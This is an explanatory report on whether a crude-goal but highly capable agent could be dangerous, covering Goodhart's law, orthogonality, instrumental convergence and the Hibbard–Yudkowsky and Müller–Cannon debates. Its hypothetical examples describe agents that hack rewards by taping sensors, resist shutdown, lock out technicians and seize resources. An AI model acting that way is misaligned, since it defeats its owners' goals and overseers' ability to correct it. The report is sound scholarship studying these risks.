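# Can a simple-minded agent with crude drives be dangerous when it has powerful capabilities?

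## The question and the terms it uses

A capability-goal mismatch occurs when an agent's power to act far exceeds the quality of the goal that directs it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that such a mismatch could do great harm even if no one acted with malice. The idea has since become a standard argument in AI safety, the study of how artificial systems cause harm and how people might prevent it. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent clever enough to be dangerous could have a crude goal. Computer scientists have modelled the mismatch and looked for it in experiments. Animals and people with simple inborn drives offer another comparison.

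Suppose a household robot is built to keep a floor clean. It has a dust sensor, and its designers reward it whenever the sensor reads zero. The first version has a broom and a single rule, which is to sweep wherever there is dust. A zero reading is a decent sign of a clean floor, because the robot can get one only by sweeping. It may knock over a vase or push dust under a rug, where the sensor does not reach, but the owner notices and fixes the problem in an afternoon.

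The second version of the robot has the same sensor and the same reward, but it can also plan, buy things and break into other computers. This gives it many more ways to bring the dust reading to zero. It can tape over the sensor, rewrite the number the sensor reports, or order sealant and coat the carpet. Because people and pets shed dust, it can change the code on the front door while the family is out to lock them out. It also has a reason to stop a technician from fitting a better sensor, which could raise future readings.

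Cleaning robots are a common example in this literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper that set out research problems for the field, uses one to illustrate two faults in a goal. If the robot breaks a vase while cleaning, that is a negative side effect, which arises because a goal that covers only one task gives no weight to anything else in the room. If the robot tapes over its sensor, that is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose.

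### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its maker put in. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Much of Wiener's worry was about speed. A machine can act faster than its maker can follow without being more intelligent, and the maker's criticism may then come long after it could help. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight wars from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the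 machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition about interruption matters because a machine with a bad purpose is mostly a nuisance if it is slow and people can reach its off switch.

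### Agents, goals and drives

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on some goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a similar notion called agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, meets his definition, but a thermostat does not. The robot with the broom is close to the thermostat, while the robot that plans is fully an agent.

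An agent's goal system scores outcomes and so determines what the agent pursues. A primary drive is a motivation in that system that does not derive from any other goal, such as hunger in an animal or a reward signal in a machine. Primary drives need not be harmful. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) argue that much of what people value grew out of emotional systems they share with other mammals, including attachment, playfulness and anxiety. They propose these systems as a starting point for a machine's goals. Capability is how well an agent can bring outcomes about through reasoning, speed, skill and access to tools.

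The word "simple-minded" can mean three things. An agent may have a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand. It may have a complex goal but a crude way of detecting whether it has been met, such as using a dust sensor to judge whether a home is clean and pleasant. Or it may reason badly and fail to look ahead.

The second fault is less obvious than the others. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that count as high as possible, the robot can skip the chess and increase the number directly. Omohundro's cure is to define the goal by what should happen in the world. This is right but incomplete, because a machine learns about the world through sensors and records, so its designers still have to find a way to connect the goal to the games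 themselves.

"Hardware" is also ambiguous. It can mean computing power, or the tools and access through which an agent acts, such as motors, money, passwords or a network connection. A chess engine on a supercomputer has plenty of computing power but almost no tools or access. Wiener's bottle factory has a great deal of machinery and very little computing power.

Crude programs with wide access exist, and people argue only about how much harm they do. Strong planners with simple goals also exist, in closed worlds such as board games. The dispute is about an agent that reasons well about the real world and has the means to act in it, but still pursues a simple goal or follows a crude detector. Some philosophers hold that such an agent is impossible, because anything that clever would see that its goal was stupid.

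### Goodhart's law

The dust sensor is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies tend to fail when people use them as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern made popular, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

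*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists four forms the failure can take, drawn from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so selecting by the proxy partly selects for error. For example, a basketball coach who drafts on height alone gets tall players but misses some good ones. In the extremal form, hard optimisation leads to conditions where the proxy no longer matches the goal. Ordinary sweeping cleans the floor and lowers the dust reading, but perhaps the reading can stay at zero all day only if the sensor is covered. In the causal form, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial form, another agent learns what the proxy is and exploits it.

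A proxy can mislead even when it looks reasonable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot with three rooms to clean. A clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. A robot that counts clean rooms will prefer the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to the kitchen alone, worth 3. In this example, a proxy is open to hacking exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

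The law is a tendency, however, and it has exceptions. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two, and ask what happens to G as an optimiser pushes M higher and higher. They distinguish four outcomes:

- No Goodhart effect: M stays informative and G rises to its maximum.
- Benign: M stops being informative about G, but G rises to its maximum anyway.
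- Weak: the expected value of G stays below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- Strong: the expected value of G falls to its minimum, so that further optimisation does real damage.

Whether the effect of Goodhart's law is weak or strong depends largely on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports only a very weak effect when discrepancies follow a normal bell curve, and a strong one when extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal. The law therefore doesn't prove that a flawed goal must end in disaster.

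### The argument for danger

The case that a mismatch is dangerous rests on four premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. *The goal omits things people value.* *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, gives the example of a robot with orders to move a box from one place to another. The order is silent about the vase in the way. Studies of animals and humans with simple drives test this premise, since they show what a simple goal leaves out, and so do incident records, which show what real designers forgot.
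2. *Capability raises the efficiency of pursuit.* Sarma and Hay imagine a domestic robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious, knows nothing of the family's affection for it, and cooks it. A less able robot with the same goal would have produced a bad dinner. Experiments that raise capability while holding the goal fixed test this premise.
3. *Efficient pursuit sacrifices what the goal omits.* This does not follow from the premises before it. A better broom cleans the floor faster and leaves the vase alone. The omitted things suffer when they compete with the goal for money, space or time, or when destroying them is the cheapest route. Mathematical models work out when that happens, and experiments check whether it does.
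4. *The agent has no motive to stop.* A goal that scores only dust readings gives no credit for pausing to ask whether the designers meant something else. Philosophical arguments about whether intelligence would supply such a motive test this premise. Research on whether agents can recognise the limits of their own understanding bears on it as well, because an agent that never suspects a mistake has no occasion to pause.

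If all four premises hold, greater capability brings greater loss unless someone else stops the agent. That no one will do so is in effect a hidden fifth premise, which Wiener addressed when he wrote about speed. Incidents are persuasive because they test the premises together, but it is often hard to tell which premise explains the outcome.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known defence of the first premise in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each added condition rules out one of a vast number of bad ways to fulfil the wish,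 and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of the wisher's values.

That conclusion is too strong for most practical purposes, since a weak device with a narrow job can be safe enough with a much shorter instruction. But the example does show that something can have great power to bring about outcomes without being intelligent in the ordinary sense. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky added that his point concerns how much a system would have to value, and that he was not claiming a very intelligent machine would fail to understand human wishes. The fourth premise depends on the same distinction between understanding a wish and valuing it. A robot could understand that its owner dislikes the taped sensor and still have no reason to remove the tape.

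### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent axes of a graph. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A method for finding good plans works the same way whether the goal is to cure a disease or to compute the decimals of pi.

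Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very limited system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Sarma and Hay add that the abilities an agent needs depend on its goal: a program that sorts family photographs needs computer vision but has little use for computer algebra. The thesis is also about what is possible, not which goals real designers or training methods will produce, although Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If true, the thesis removes one reason to think a powerful agent would be safe, but it does not by itself show that a dangerous agent is likely.

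### Instrumental convergence and the "basic AI drives"

A crude goal can give rise to sophisticated intermediate aims that the agent's designers did not write into it. Omohundro (2008) opened his paper on the "basic AI drives" by asking what harm could come from a chess-playing robot. A robot can't play chess while it is off, so one whose goal is chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Extra computing power improves its play and money buys chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to acquire both. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the reasoning to copies, since a robot that spreads copies of itself around loses less when one of them breaks.

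Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, which makes many intelligent agents likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, protecting one's goals from change, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. If its goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could go on gathering resources after making them in order to check the count again and again, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

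Omohundro used the word "drive", somewhat confusingly, for tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom objected that the word suggests an urge pulling at the will, and noted that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. In this report's terms, Omohundro's drives are not primary drives, because they derive from some other goal.

The thesis also has limits that its best-known example obscures. Actual chess engines do not resist shutdown, however well they play. According to Carlsmith, this is because an agent can see the value of staying switched on only if it has what he calls strategic awareness, a model of the world broad enough to include people, computers and the effects of having power over them. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, models only the game. More computing power would make it better at Go but no more likely to resist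 shutdown. Bostrom himself notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways of getting them, or that faces rivals of similar strength.

### Three grades of danger

"Dangerous" covers three kinds of outcome. The least serious is accidental damage that ends when the action ends, as when the robot breaks the vase. More serious is damage that persists because the agent has set something in motion or because nobody knows that it needs stopping. The robot might place a standing order for sealant, which keeps arriving and draining the family's account after the robot is off. The most serious is resistance to correction, in which the agent acts to defeat attempts to stop or change it, for instance by locking out the technician.

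Carlsmith sharply distinguishes this last grade from those before it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it does not try to spread. An agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, perhaps with more intelligence than they have. He argues that a system without that motive can still do much harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and that it will not fight to keep that power. Pathogens and computer viruses come closer to resisting containment because they copy themselves, but they do not plan.

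Accidental damage requires only a flawed goal and enough strength to break something. Persistent damage requires reach, speed or an inattentive owner. To resist correction, an agent normally has to foresee it and have the means to prevent it. An agent that is simple-minded in the sense of reasoning poorly would lack that foresight. Wiener's bottle factory can do persistent damage, even ruin its owner, but it can't stop him from turning it off once he has seen the warehouse.

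## Arguments over whether a highly capable agent could have a crude goal

A common objection to the argument for danger is that the agent it describes could not exist. A cleaning robot that can rewrite the code on a front door must know a good deal about doors, software and families, so it would surely also know that the family wants to come home. It seems odd that a robot that knew this would lock them out, and a robot too stupid to know it seems too stupid to be much of a threat.

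People who doubt that a highly capable agent would have a crude goal may think that it would not misunderstand its goal, or that an agent that understood what people wanted would come to want it too. Or they may accept that an agent could understand what people wanted and not care, but doubt that anyone would build one. An argument that settles one of these points can leave the others open.

### The smile detector

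In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed making very intelligent machines safe by giving them unconditional love for all humans as their "primary, innate emotion". Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines, so that human happiness rewarded the machine and human unhappiness punished it.

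Yudkowsky criticised the plan in a draft chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligent machine that took its values from the network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Another critic of Yudkowsky's, Richard Loosemore, later called this scenario the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

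In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its hard-wired recognition of human expressions would be more accurate than a person's.

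Yudkowsky replied in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that the machine doesn't get to look over its code and return it if it does the wrong thing, because the machine *is* the code. He added that early in its development the machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers have no chance to correct it about them. By the time it can make them, a vast number of smiley faces outweighs the trainers' frowns.

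Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story that he admitted might not be true. In the story, researchers working for the US Army trained a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. It then sorted 100 new photos perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on other photos. The researchers had taken their tank photos on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky thought a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake. In a later message, Hibbard denied that this demonstrated a general problem.

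Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories* (2008). He argued that telling two images apart is easy, since a computer only has to check whether their pixels match. Deciding which images count as smiles is much harder, because nothing in an image labels it as a smile. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A training set of a few smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car fits a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles just as well as one that excludes them, so which rule the machine adopts depends on how it generalises.

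This counting argument can't show that the smile detector in particular would fail, because it applies to every category a machine learns from examples, including many that machines learn well. Hibbard had some reason to expect better detectors.

His charge of contradiction is weaker, because he treats the machine's detector and its knowledge of the world as the same thing. A machine would need a world model accurate enough to distinguish a smiley face from a person in order to control a galaxy. But the detector that determines rewards is a separate part, and in Hibbard's plan the engineers fix it in place before the machine becomes very intelligent. The machine could therefore know that a molecular smiley face is not a person and still earn a reward for making one.

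Yudkowsky also considered a machine with a perfect smile detector. It would behave well at first, while it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire a human face into a permanent smile and start making copies. The detector would have classified all of those faces correctly, so improving it would not fix the problem, which would lie in the choice of smiles as the goal.

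Hibbard had already revised his plan in 2004. The machine would keep learning what happiness was, guided by the agreement of the people it recognised at the time, so the engineers would no longer freeze its happiness detector. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, since a machine that seeks it could mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying yes.

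### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thought people underestimate such problems because they picture programming as giving orders to a person. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), he wrote that they imagine a ghost inside the computer that reads the program and decides how to follow it. One of his examples was a student whose program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it. The student thought the computer should put the steps in the right order because the right answer was obvious.

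A computer has no such common sense unless someone builds it in. Deep Blue, the chess computer, made better moves than its programmers could have written down, but each move was still a consequence of their code. Similarly, a machine will notice that its goal is stupid and reject it only if something in its design or training leads it to do so.

The ghost argument shows only that designers would have to build such judgement into an agent, not that they can't. A reader of the essay pointed out that the student would have been right in a functional programming language, where the computer can work out the order of the steps for itself. Designers can give a language that ability, and they might be able to give an agent better judgement about its goals.

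### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Some writers make the same point with a genie. Suppose a man asks an extremely intelligent genie to fulfil his values, and it leaves him standing in a heap of ashes. An extremely intelligent genie wouldn't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to do what he asked, and nobody had built it to hate anyone. With these explanations ruled out, the disaster can seem impossible.

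The conclusion doesn't follow, because the genie may have understood the man and not cared. An agent uses its model of the world to work out what is true and what will happen if it acts, and it uses its goal system to score the results. The owner's wishes are facts about the world, so a more intelligent agent will model them more accurately, but a better model doesn't change how the agent scores what it predicts. The cleaning robot can predict in detail how angry the family will be at the locked door. If its goal system counts only dust readings, that anger will affect its plans only if it affects the readings, for example because an angry owner might send for a technician.

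Designers could tell an agent that is clever enough to work out what people mean to do what they mean. This would help if the agent's goal system scored outcomes by its best understanding of people's wishes. But the designers have to create that goal system first, perhaps while the agent is still too limited to understand the instruction. They therefore have to rely on proxies for what they mean, which may be wrong.

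A goal based on dust readings gives an agent no reason to rewrite that goal, even if the agent later becomes clever enough to see exactly what its designers should have done and might be able to make the change. The designers can't use that later understanding when they write the agent's initial code.

If Hibbard is right that a superintelligent machine would know what its makers meant, it wouldn't misunderstand them, but it might still not care. The argument about the genie shows only that understanding what someone meant doesn't guarantee caring about it. It doesn't show that an agent that understands but doesn't care is likely, or that designers can't build one that does care.

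The part about timing is the most open to doubt. If a system learns much about what people want before its designers set its goal, they may be able to base the goal on what it has learned. Language models learn in roughly that order. But researchers disagree about what the models' grasp of human values shows, and some models use a hack and then, when asked, answer that it was unwanted.

### Can common sense come without values?

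In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called the apparent contradiction the "singularity paradox", after the singularity, a supposed point at which machines become superintelligent. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his remark that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess common sense".

"Common sense" can mean knowing how people live and what they usually want. An agent without this knowledge would fail at most plans that involve people. But when we say that someone who locks a family out of its home has no common sense, we may also mean that he doesn't care about ordinary concerns as much as most people do. The paradox is convincing if common sense means only the knowledge, but it needs a further argument to show that a highly capable agent would also share these concerns.

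In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responded to an example from another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, in which a climate control system decides to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell argued that human intelligence is a closely integrated system. Emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest of it, and even our supposedly irrational biases may help us function as social beings. She expected a generally intelligent machine to develop its objectives along with its other abilities by living in human society and culture, not to have engineers simply insert them. Its common sense, values and social judgement would then temper how it pursued those objectives.

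If Mitchell is right, an agent that understood people would also share some of their values, which is a much stronger claim than that it would not misunderstand them. But she offers this as a belief and says she can't prove it. Her evidence comes from humans, a single kind of intelligence with a particular history. Human intelligence does come with values, but they are not always good ones, and people with plenty of social judgement have used it to commit fraud.

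*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related argument from biology. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so values are part of evolved intelligence from the start. The paper concludes that stories about machines turning the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic, because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The biological point is sound, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. An evolved organism's values favour its own survival, and a clever animal can be very dangerous to other species. A machine shaped in a similar way might have values closely tied to its intelligence and still be indifferent to us.

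The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an earlier version of the objection. He held that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it without understanding the problems it was causing them. Russell replied in October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that the program might understand the harm perfectly well but have no reason to count it as a problem. If the best plan for reaching its goal harms people, then the people who set the goal left out something they value.

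This is a good reply to Brooks, whose objection is only about understanding. Russell's broader case for the orthogonality thesis is less conclusive. He argues that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. That is true of a car because its designers keep the destination separate from the skill of driving, but Mitchell claims that a general mind can't have that separation. Russell's stronger evidence is that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, works with any reward signal that designers supply. But this shows only how people train current systems, and doesn't prove that a system could become generally intelligent whatever its reward.

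### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon made the objection more precise. They accept that a machine might become superintelligent and escape human control. They also accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which they state as "any level of intelligence can go with any goals". People commonly combine these two premises to conclude that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. According to Müller and Cannon, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

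In the premise about superintelligence, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon allow that general intelligence may include instrumental intelligence, but the thesis would then cover only part of what a superintelligent machine could do.

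One way to repair the argument is to use general intelligence in both premises. But humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and give it up. A machine that far exceeded humans in virtually every domain should be able to do the same. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to explain why the machine couldn't reflect, wouldn't bother, would never change its mind, or would change its mind and then fail to act.

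Their other attempt uses instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but is not dangerous, because it models only the game. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside what Müller and Cannon call its frame, the range of things it treats as relevant. People do this easily. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

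An agent that resists shutdown is already thinking about more than its game, and Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should widen only that far. They imagine an improved program called AlphaGo+++. People expect it to work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line between the thoughts it can and can't have is arbitrary.

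Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would make it pointless to reflect on goals. They object that defenders of the argument haven't stated or justified this view, and that relativist defenders could call human extinction bad only by their own standards. The other assumption is that a machine might know what was right but lack the motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon question whether this is possible, and whether a machine with no motivation at all would be dangerous. But a machine without moral motivation can still have other motivation, as AlphaGo+++ would with its goal of winning at Go.

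### Replies to Müller and Cannon

The mathematician Häggström (2021) argued in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals and might sometimes do so. But he thought it would rarely change a final goal, because it would need some standard for judging the alternative. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. Until it switches, it still judges everything by the number of paperclips, and switching would usually produce fewer.

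An agent can sometimes serve its current goal best by changing it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to change its goal to preserving ecosystems. The captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker obeys, but will destroy it and every paperclip it can find if it refuses. The paperclip maker agrees, because changing its goal is the best way to get paperclips. Häggström had explored such cases with James Miller and Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They concluded that the thesis needs a weaker form, in which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in some environment, though perhaps not in every one.

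Häggström also answered the list of thoughts by arguing that greater intelligence only makes an agent less likely to believe false things. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better when everything else is equal, and AlphaGo+++ would be right to reject the idea. If "better" means something that doesn't depend on the program's goal, such as causing less suffering, AlphaGo+++ could agree that keeping a promise is better and still have no reason to care. Readers made a similar point in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion that Müller and Cannon joined. One wrote that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

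Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans do change their goals after thinking about them. Another participant in the discussion suggested that people do this by weighing some of their desires against others, and that those desires ultimately come from innate instincts. On this account, the person who gives up counting sand does so because he is also bored, lonely or curious. An agent with only one crude drive would have no other desire to weigh against it. Psychologists and philosophers have not settled whether this account is right, but if it is, crude goals could be more stable than complicated ones.

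The discussion also raised AIXI-tl as a possible counterexample. This theoretical agent plans extremely well in pursuit of a fixed reward, though it would need far too much computation for anyone to build it. Someone objected that AIXI-tl can't reason about its goals at all, so it can't show whether an agent could reason about its goals and keep them. Müller and Cannon had made much the same point in their paper. The objection is correct, but AIXI-tl does suggest that planning across a wide range of situations doesn't logically require the ability to question one's goal. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of agents that people could actually build.

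Häggström conceded that his case would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He was sceptical of this combination but didn't rule it out. He also admitted that part of his argument was circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why a brilliant machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström had replied that a machine that switched for this reason could never really have had making paperclips as its final goal. That reply assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

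Even if all three claims were true, people might not be safe. Häggström noted that if the true morality were to create as much pleasure as possible, a machine might rearrange all available matter, including us, to do that.

He credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of a middle position, which depends on how many goals an agent could reach by reflection and then keep. The answer would be nearly all goals if the orthogonality thesis is right and perhaps only one if the three moral claims are right. It could also be any number in between, with some crude goals surviving reflection and others not. Nobody knows how many would survive, so neither side has shown that intelligence always preserves crude goals or always corrects them.

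### Whether anyone would build one

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some writers exaggerate the danger by showing that a hostile agent is possible in theory and then treating it as likely in practice. The criticism is fair, since the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks engineers will avoid building a dangerous agent. In a passage that Russell quotes, Pinker says people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" and assume that robots will want to depose their masters. According to Russell, Pinker also expects the culture of safety in advanced societies to remove any serious risks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued similarly that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in.

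Russell replied that instrumental convergence would give a machine a reason to stay switched on even without an instinct for self-preservation. This answers LeCun only for agents with what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Russell also pointed out that a culture of safety depends on people identifying possible failures, so it can't be a reason to stop looking for them. He added that the same culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima.

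Pinker's confidence is most reasonable when a flawed goal causes visible problems early. If the cleaning robot tapes over its sensor in the laboratory, its designers will fix the fault before they sell the robot. But Yudkowsky's smile machine behaves well while it is weak, because pleasing people is the only way it can get smiles, so an ordinary safety test would not reveal the flaw. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep raising capability, because it is useful for almost any purpose, and it is much easier to check whether a new system writes better software than whether it has better values.

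Müller and Cannon criticize the standard argument, but they don't expect safety culture or the machine's own good sense to remove the danger. They think the main problem we actually face is highly capable instrumental AI, which could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that such a machine would be a general superintelligence.

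## Arguments over whether an agent can miss the limits of its own understanding

An agent that suspected it had made a mistake might stop and check, but the argument that a crude, powerful agent is dangerous assumes it has no motive to do so. Some critics reply that any very capable agent would know it sometimes makes mistakes, and would treat a plan that horrified everyone around it as a sign that it had made another. This reply is more convincing for some kinds of mistake than for others.

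### Four things an agent can fail to doubt

Suppose the cleaning robot is about to coat the living-room carpet with sealant. It may have a fact wrong, such as believing that a tin of paint stripper contains sealant. It may have reasoned badly, by making an arithmetic error or stopping its search before finding a better plan. It may lack a concept, such as that of an allergy, and so won't consider whether the fumes will make somebody ill. Or its goal may be wrong, since the family never wanted a dust reading of zero for its own sake.

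The robot can correct its belief about the tin by reading the label, and it can catch its mistake in the sum by doing the sum another way. The missing concept is harder to find because the robot can't look up something it has never thought of, though it may look for an explanation if somebody's coughing surprises it. It has some reason to make these corrections, because truer beliefs, sounder reasoning and richer concepts will generally help it get lower dust readings. It has no similar reason to correct its goal, because the readings can't show that low readings are the wrong thing to pursue.

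### Loosemore's Maverick Nanny

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that a very capable agent with a disastrous plan would notice that something had gone wrong inside it. The nanny comes from a 2012 *New Yorker* article in which Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, that puts everyone on an intravenous drip of the brain chemical dopamine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of AI, had published a similar story about a machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore pointed out that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, and found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

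He thought these stories seemed plausible only because their tellers were imagining one kind of machine, which he named Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as symbols with clear meanings, joins them into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth and derives new statements by fixed rules. A separate component holds the machine's goals, also written as statements, breaks them into subgoals and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, a number that measures how much the machine prefers an outcome.

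Loosemore's alternative was a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many small elements that may mean nothing on their own keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A constraint is weak if enough others can outweigh it. The system's motivation would work in the same way, so a single badly worded goal could not make the whole system malfunction. Loosemore counted people as swarm systems, so by his count about seven billion swarm systems had reached human-level general intelligence, while no logical machine had.

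According to Loosemore, people who tell stories like the nanny's also assume that the machine follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Such a machine can hold uncertain beliefs, but once it reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have led it to a foolish one. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan must be the result of a design error, it goes ahead anyway.

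Yet a superintelligent machine would know a good deal about its own weaknesses. It would know that its more abstract symbols apply to the world only vaguely, that new information can overturn old, and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that changes to its reasoning software can have unexpected effects, and that it has to cut its searches short, which sometimes changes the answer. The machine would therefore know it was fallible but act as if it were not. Loosemore thought no coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction.

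He drew two predictions from it. The first, which he added in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, is that such a machine would never become powerful. If it could ignore overwhelming evidence against the dopamine plan, it had presumably ignored evidence many times during its development, so it would not have learned enough to outwit anyone. The second is that a logical machine clever enough to see the contradiction would redesign itself. It would drop the doctrine, take in as much context as possible and become a swarm relaxation system, with the code that checks its plans against people's intentions in a secure place.

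### Doubting every belief and keeping the goal

Readers of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* objected that nobody had assumed the doctrine. Some of them argued in the comments that the nanny could be like the genie that understands a wish but doesn't care about it.

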